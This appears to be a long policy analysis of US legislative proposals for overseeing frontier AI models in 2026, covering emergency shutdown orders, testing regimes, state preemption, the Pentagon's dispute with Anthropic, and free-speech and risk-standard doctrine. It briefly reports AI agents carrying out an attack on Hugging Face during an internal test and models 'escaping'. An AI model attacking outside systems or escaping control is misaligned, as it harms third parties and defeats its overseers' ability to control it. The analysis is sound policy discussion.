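The forum post supports one change from the sponsors' draft of June 2026. That draft covered only developers with enough revenue, so a rich laboratory with no products could have trained frontier models without having any duties under it. The bill now applies its basic duties to such a laboratory, but the two upper tiers still require revenue as well as spending. A company that spent $5 billion and had no revenue would therefore be exempt from the annual audit.

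The developer chooses its own verifier and presumably pays it, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To discourage this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and allows a verifier's licence to be revoked. It also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over harm caused by a model they assessed. This may persuade cautious firms to take the work, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

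Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by deaths, injuries and property damage. A verifier that concludes a model poses such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time if the Secretary makes a new finding.

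Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March 2027. The developer would have until 11 March to apply for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. If it applied on 11 March, he would have to decide by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April unless he issued a final order by then, and a final order starting that day would run until 14 July. The developer could ask him to lift it at any point, and he would have 14 days to answer.

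Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years. Each order must describe what creates the risk, what would end the restriction and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to do so. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. In June, Anthropic received much less than these rules would require.

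The bill would not have helped Anthropic much with judicial review, though. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except to hear a claim that the statute itself was unconstitutional. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. Under section 8, officials could impose and lift a shutdown of that length before any judge considered whether the facts justified it.

The bill also takes power away from the executive branch. Section 8(l) makes these orders the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block a restriction imposed on that ground in any other way. This may be the bill's most attractive clause for people who distrust both the developers and the administration.

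The clause's reach depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future Secretary could say that this is a different ground from catastrophic risk. The clause covers actions that rest on catastrophic risk "in whole or in substantial part", so a court could look beyond the stated reason. It would need evidence of the officials' actual reasons, which they might claim was classified.

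### Compulsory testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, before the events that prompted the House bills. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to handling secret work. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the department whatever it requested, which could include the models' weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

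The bill makes testing compulsory but sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the tests went badly. The Secretary of Energy would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and a later Congress would decide when to block a model. This order makes sense if nobody yet knows which models should be blocked, but officials would have no power to stop a release in the meantime.

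### The four bills compared

| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of "covered foundation models" | Companies earning $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |
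| Who reviews | NSA | Homeland Security, after an incident | Private auditors and licensed verifiers; Commerce in an emergency | Department of Energy |
| Time limits | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Five days to answer a petition; no limit on the order | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | No deadline for a test |
| Remedy | No deployment until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | Order to restrict, suspend or shut down | Order to suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | No deployment without taking part |
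| Penalty | Not given by MeriTalk | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order; prison if wilful | At least $1 million a day |
| Floor or ceiling for state law | Not given by MeriTalk | Neither; no clause on state AI laws | Ceiling as introduced; floor in Trahan's revision | Neither; no clause on state AI laws |

The bills could work together because they apply at different stages. Gottheimer's would have the government review a system before launch, and Lieu's would ensure that a company could shut its system down. The FRONTIER Act has the most complete emergency procedure but no routine government test before release. Passing all of them unchanged would create conflicts, because section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act forbids any other provision from authorizing restrictions on the same ground unless that provision expressly refers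 to section 8.

The three reporting bills also set different deadlines. After learning of an incident covered by all three, a developer would have three days to report it under the FRONTIER Act, seven under Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act and 15 under the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) gives the seven-day figure for Moran's bill.

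### A floor or a ceiling for state law

A federal statute can override, or preempt, state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws could do neither, and Lieu's office responded that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast. A company that wants one national rulebook therefore needs a statute, as does an official who wants to stop a model.

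The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the Act is aimed at. States could still protect children, decide what AI their own agencies buy, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

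The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted more state law. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years. It would have overridden a California law on training data as well as the safety laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

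The July bill won over some of the draft's critics. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that supports mandatory audits, praising the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". The bill preempts state law on fewer subjects than the draft did, but it drops the draft's three-year limit on preemption, so states would be barred from regulating those subjects until Congress changed the law.

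The argument for a ceiling is that a developer releases the same model in every state, so audits under three different laws could cost three times as much as one audit and find the same things. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the bill, said he preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). The argument for a floor is that Congress may set a weak standard and leave it unchanged for years, while the states keep learning. California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws before Congress passed anything.

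Trahan has since moved towards a floor. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill that would keep more protective state laws and preempt weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, summarize a Politico report that the revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI systems do much of the work of building the next models (recursive self-improvement). They add that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

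A federal floor would do little for developers who want uniform rules. It would preempt only weaker state laws, which changes almost nothing for a company that already has to meet the stronger federal standard, and the company would still have to follow the strictest state's law. By accepting a floor, Obernolte would give up most of what his side got from the bargain. Lieu has said he would reject a ceiling, although he accepted in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". He is drafting a testing and audit bill that also sets a floor.

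### Is Congress too slow?

Critics of this view can point to AI bills that Congress has not passed. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill in the previous Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but it did not become law. Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers went to a committee in May 2025 and had not had a markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, by late November 2026. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to get his kill switch bill "across the finish line this year" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*), but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November.

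Putting a law into practice would also take time. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to write the main regulations. Large developers would have to publish their plans and hire auditors by 1 March 2028. The largest would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take on a client, which could easily mean late 2028. Developers will have released several generations of models by then.

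The delay is shorter for emergency orders. Section 8 has no waiting period, so the Secretary could issue one soon after the law took effect, once he had appointed the under secretary he must consult. Congress can also move quickly when enough members want a law. In the spring of 2024, the President signed a revised version of the TikTok bill about seven weeks after the original was introduced, though members had been arguing about the app for years.

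Supporters can also argue that Congress only needs to create the power once, because agencies can update the details. The bills differ in how much updating they allow. Homeland Security would revise the AI Kill Switch Act's definitions every year and could broaden or narrow them. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a more efficient training method produced a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, officials would have no authority over it until Congress amended the act. Because training keeps getting more efficient, the power to lower the threshold seems more necessary than the power to raise it.

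The slowness of Congress is a good reason to keep the voluntary program running while members debate, but not to stretch export control law. A court can strike down a weak legal theory just when officials need to rely on it, leaving them without any legal power to act.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November 2026, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Data centers may account for much of that figure, since voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict them. But an AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI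 was developing too fast.

The current bills expire with this Congress on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In November, Lieu still hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. Crowell & Moring thought the outgoing Congress might act on AI chip exports, which were getting most of the attention after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent.

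In the new Congress, a bill will usually need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need two-thirds of each house, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member votes. AP reports that the President has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, but he could still sign a narrow bill, particularly one his Super Intelligence Force had recommended.

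Some Republicans are interested. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Moran is one of three chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. Lieu will become chair of the House Democratic Caucus in January, a leadership post that gives him a say in what reaches the floor. Purser told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress".

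But Democrats have not settled on a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, proposes testing led by NIST. Members also have not agreed on which committee should do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

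Preemption could decide whether the bill passes. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would please most Democrats and many states, but it would give Republicans and developers less reason to support the bill, and Democrats will need Republican votes. A ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules, might win those Republican votes but lose Lieu's vote.

Mandatory incident reporting looks easier to pass than a power to stop models. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, Moran's bill and a policy framework from Senator Maria Cantwell all include it. The charter of the President's Super Intelligence Force also mentions a possible notification law. A reporting law would help officials learn of the next escape within days, but they would still need authority from another statute to respond.

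## The view that the government should have little power over releases

The bills before Congress would all give officials some power over frontier models. Critics, many of them libertarians, doubt that officials would use that power well even if Congress granted it properly. They expect officials to favour friendly companies. They also think that withholding a model hurts defenders more than attackers, and that much of what people do with AI is speech.

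People can hold this view without thinking the models are harmless. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, was inclined to believe the people who had seen the government's briefings on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but he still opposed the June shutdown.

### What defenders lose

Mozilla had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and in a single release of Firefox its team fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. The June order then cut off defenders' access to a newer model, Mythos 5, for two weeks or more.

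Krikorian argues that attackers lost less, because rival models were catching up. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated cyberattack with many steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview completed it three times. This is weak evidence about the shutdown, because ten attempts are too few to show a difference between the two models and neither was the one Lutnick restricted.

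His figures on repairs also complicate the argument. Maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws, about 6 per cent, and he says the scarce resource is the capacity to triage and patch. If attackers get the same model while most of the flaws are still open, they may benefit first. That is a good reason to give defenders a head start, as Executive Order 14409 tries to do, rather than to withdraw the model from attackers and defenders alike.

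The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues more broadly against controlling models at the source. It compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and most dangerous where people use it, and argues that uranium is becoming the wrong comparison. On this view, policy should focus on the services people use to access a model, with identity checks, monitoring and security controls. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist who now works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, has also long argued for policing harmful uses instead of the technology.

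Rules on use work well against a criminal who hacks a hospital with an AI model. They would have done little about the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during an internal test and there was no customer to police.

### Discretion without rules

The Cato Institute complains that AI companies took on more and more duties in 2026 while nobody defined the government's powers over them. No agency is clearly responsible for judging whether a company has kept its commitments, and there is no set threshold for failure. Officials can act without publishing reasons. A President could therefore withdraw a model because he thought its answers "too woke" and call the decision a security measure.

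Cato also points out that the FTC, which is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, intends to treat ideological bias in AI models as a possible deceptive practice. A developer under investigation for a real security failure might reasonably wonder whether making its chatbot's answers more agreeable to the FTC would help its case.

Some companies already suspect favouritism. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said the controls on Anthropic had "a flavor of picking winners and losers". Another source warned that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The International Center for Law & Economics worries that AI policy blurs national security with the protection of established companies. Even an honest review can protect established companies,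 because a company of twenty people may not be able to spare engineers to help reviewers for a month, as OpenAI can.

Cato goes too far when it claims that a company cannot turn to the courts. A customer sued over Lutnick's letter, although Lutnick lifted the controls before any judge ruled. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon lasted long enough for two courts to examine the government's reasons and reach different results.

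### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Throughout this use, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million while those terms were in place.

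That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to label the company a danger to national security and also to treat it as essential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

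The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notices from him under two procurement statutes. Each statute has its own process for judicial review, so Anthropic sued in two courts (Mayer Brown, 2026).

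| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protects the Pentagon's national security systems | Protects federal technology purchases more generally |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
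| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Blocked by an injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the designation and both announcements. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes her calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". At that stage she had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. In August she ruled for the company on most of its claims, including those under the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act.

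To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. His reasons included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no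 riskier than any other "black box" model. Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" in their contract talks.

The government argued that it had reacted to Anthropic's bargaining position and would have done so even if the company had kept quiet. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and nobody there had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

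The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war.

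In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a company can create a supply-chain risk without malice. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They held that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks, and they rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim.

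Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly is not the kind of risk the statute covers (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

Supporters of the Pentagon had already criticized Lin's ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a fair point about purchasing, since a general who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, but it does not explain why a defense contractor should have had to stop using Claude for its payroll.

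On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled on it by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

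For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in defense work. Other agencies may still buy it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could use the court's reading of section 4713 against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

The designation did not stop Anthropic from releasing a model to the public. But people who distrust release powers can reasonably worry that an official who would punish a critic through procurement law would do the same through a licensing law. The Cato Institute joined two free speech groups, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in supporting Anthropic in both courts (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026)).

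The San Francisco case also gives some support to people who want Congress to write a careful statute. Section 3252 required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and Lin could point out that the record didn't show he had considered one. Without that requirement, she would have had less to judge his decision against.

### Threats behind a voluntary program

Officials can also put pressure on a company without a formal order. The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young readers. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited one distributor soon afterwards to ask what he had done about the books. The commission had no power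 to ban anything, but the distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and the Court held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship.

The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its support for gun rights. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten government action to punish or suppress its speech. To tell persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's words, tone and power, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

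Michael's remarks in October are the best-known test of whether review is "voluntary" under these cases. He now manages the government's relationship with AI developers for the Super Intelligence Force, and he spoke to The Information the day after the force's first official meeting. The Information's headline, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, makes his remarks sound like a direct threat. Stan's (2026) account in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* is milder. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, Michael said they were and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. He also said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

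Cato thinks this could be jawboning, the use of official pressure to get what the law does not require. Most of the *Vullo* factors support that view. Michael named a penalty and a company that had suffered it. He does not run the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the Rhode Island commission also had no power to prosecute. Developers probably took him seriously, especially after OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

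However, *Vullo* protects speech, and Michael was apparently talking about security. An official who tells a factory to accept an inspection or face lawful enforcement has not censored anyone. A developer would have a much stronger claim if officials threatened controls after it criticized the administration. It could then cite Lin's findings about Michael's memo as evidence that the motive was not new, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling would help the government. If the threat did not follow such criticism, the developer would need to show that releasing a model is itself speech.

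Customers who lose access would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that people who blamed federal officials for the removal of social media posts could not sue, because they had not shown that official pressure was the likely cause and would probably harm them again. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 would also struggle to show that the government was the cause, since OpenAI might have limited the release anyway. OpenAI would be the best plaintiff, but it has a reason not to sue the people who will review its next model.

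### Code as speech and code as conduct

Michael defended export controls partly by pointing to past limits on exporting encryption. Those limits led to the main American cases on whether computer code is speech. In the 1990s, the government required a licence to post many encryption programs on the internet, because foreigners could download them. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish its source code.

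In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It held that his source code was speech, because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards. The rules were part of an earlier version of the same Export Administration Regulations that Lutnick cited to Anthropic. But the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though its reasoning is still useful as an argument.

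*Junger v. Daley*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 2000, is still good law. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code for a course on computers and the law. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that code also performs functions the government may have good reasons to regulate. It called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule can survive if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

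*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how the government can win under that approach. The Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court held that the program was speech but that the order targeted what the program did to a DVD.

The reasoning in *Bernstein* and *Junger* applies less well to a frontier model's weights than to source code, because the weights are billions of numbers that no programmer can read as an explanation of anything. The model's answers are closer to expression, since a user may ask for a satirical poem or a critique of the President and read the result like any other text. Almost nobody would call it expression when the same model breaks into a server. Critics consider an order withdrawing the whole model too broad because it stops the poems and critiques as well as the break-ins.

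No appeals court appears to have settled whether the First Amendment protects the release of a frontier model. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the answers of Character.AI's chatbots were speech. Lin's ruling does not help much with the question of releases, because she protected what Amodei said about Claude and did not have to decide whether Claude's answers are protected.

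### Prior restraint and *Freedman v. Maryland*

If releasing a model counts as speech, a requirement to get government approval first is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech before it happens instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

The presumption is not absolute. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Court overturned his conviction and set out what a film licensing law must include. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to ban a film, it must go to court itself and prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. The court must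 then rule promptly.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic met none of these conditions. It required a licence indefinitely and left it to Anthropic to challenge the requirement. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is better because it has deadlines, but the Commerce Secretary would not have to go to court to use it.

*Freedman* may not apply, however, because Maryland's censors judged the content of films. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court allowed a city to require permits for large events in its parks without the full *Freedman* procedure, because the permits did not depend on what people said at the events. The city still needed adequate standards for its decisions, and courts had to be able to review them effectively. A review of whether a model can break into power stations is more like Chicago's permit system, while a review of whether its answers are biased is more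 like Maryland's film censorship.

### A review narrow enough to survive

Supporters of a limited review power can draw some confidence from the Supreme Court's TikTok ruling in January 2025. The justices unanimously upheld the law that banned the app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. They assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted Congress's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. If a content-neutral security interest can justify removing a platform that so many people use to speak, it can probably justify delaying a model's release for 30 days of hacking tests. The comparison is imperfect because the Court emphasized foreign control and Anthropic is an American company.

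To get the same intermediate scrutiny, a review law would have to avoid regulating opinions. Congress could list the dangerous functions that officials may test for and forbid them to consider a model's political views or the accuracy of its answers about public affairs. Testing for hacking is the easiest to defend, because disabling a computer is conduct. Testing for help with biological weapons is harder to defend, because the danger may lie in instructions that a person reads, and a rule against instructions restricts content. The government could still cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, but the rule would face a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny.

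The law should also require officials to use the smallest restriction that would work. If vetting users or blocking one function would remove the danger, officials should not be able to withdraw the whole model. This requirement follows from intermediate scrutiny, and it would address much of Krikorian's complaint, since defenders could often keep their access. Officials would also have to explain in writing what danger the model adds to that posed by models already on the market. Under this rule, Lutnick would have had to compare Fable 5 with its rivals in June.

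Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. Congress could go further and adopt the *Freedman* safeguards, even if courts might not require them. Under those safeguards, a release would go ahead unless the government asked a judge to stop it within a fixed number of days, and the government would have to prove its case. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy is not a good reason to leave judges out.

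None of this would stop an official from using a lawful test to retaliate against a company. Congress could make that harder by separating reviewers from the people who negotiate with the same companies. Michael negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo that supported its designation, and now oversees how developers report incidents to the government. A developer that has just turned down a Pentagon contract should not have to report its next security failure to him.

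## How threat standards are built in other review laws

The phrase "significant threat" has no settled legal meaning. If officials had to find only that, they could stop almost any release, even if Congress forbade them to consider a model's politics. Lawmakers, agencies and courts have handled the same problem in quite different ways for toxic substances in factories, foreign acquisitions of American companies and imported network equipment.

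### The seven parts of a threat test

A complete threat standard specifies what kind of harm counts, how large and how likely it must be, what baseline it is measured against, how strong the evidence must be, who carries the burden of proof, and what the remedy is.

The kinds of harm a law covers limit the grounds on which officials may act. If it covers only deaths and damage to property, they can't stop a model because it spreads false rumours. The law also needs to treat the size and likelihood of harm separately, because a one per cent chance of a thousand deaths has about the same expected toll as a near certainty of ten, and the drafters have to decide whether officials may act on both.

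The baseline for judging a model's threat is what people could do without it. If a free competing model can find the same software flaws, withdrawing the model under review prevents little harm, as Anthropic argued about Claude Fable 5 in June.

The likelihood of a danger is separate from the strength of the evidence for it, though people often confuse the two. An official can be quite sure that a danger is remote, or only vaguely suspect that it is imminent. A law can therefore require strong evidence of a small risk or accept weak evidence of a large one.

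The burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is poor. Evidence about a new model usually is poor, so the burden of proof may matter more than any number in the statute. The remedy is what officials may do after making a finding, and it should vary with the other parts of the standard. For example, evidence that justifies two weeks of user identity checks may not justify withdrawing the model worldwide.

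### "Significant risk" in the Benzene case

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene is found in gasoline and solvents. Studies had linked high exposures to leukemia, but OSHA had little direct evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. It relied on its general policy for substances that cause cancer, under which it presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet.

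The U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit on workplace benzene exposure in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The statute let OSHA set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices on this point, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, so OSHA had to find that the workplaces posed a "significant risk" and that a change in practices could reduce it. The provision OSHA relied on did not state this requirement. Stevens inferred it, partly because Congress had repeatedly worried about giving the Labor Secretary too much power over industry.

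Stevens wrote that the requirement of a "significant" risk "is not a mathematical straitjacket", and he gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer clearly isn't significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapour will kill, "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant". The second risk is a million times larger than the first, and Stevens left OSHA to draw the line between them.

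OSHA might have met the test with its opponents' figures. According to industry testimony, benzene at the existing levels would kill at most two out of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is far closer to Stevens's example of a significant risk than to his trivial one. But OSHA refused to rely on the estimate and made no finding of its own about how many lives the lower limit would save, and the Court would not make that finding for it.

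Stevens and two colleagues also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show by substantial evidence that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million was "at least more likely than not" to pose a significant risk. OSHA only had to show that the odds of death were probably high enough to be significant, not that any particular worker would probably die. It could also use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. By the same reasoning, officials could restrict an AI model over a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, provided they had good evidence for the figure.

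Such evidence will be hard to get for a newly released model, which has no record comparable to the leukemia cases scientists could count among factory workers exposed to benzene in the 1940s. A numerical finding can also take so long that a developer would have replaced its model many times before the finding was ready. OSHA reissued its benzene limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, this time with estimates of the deaths the limit would prevent.

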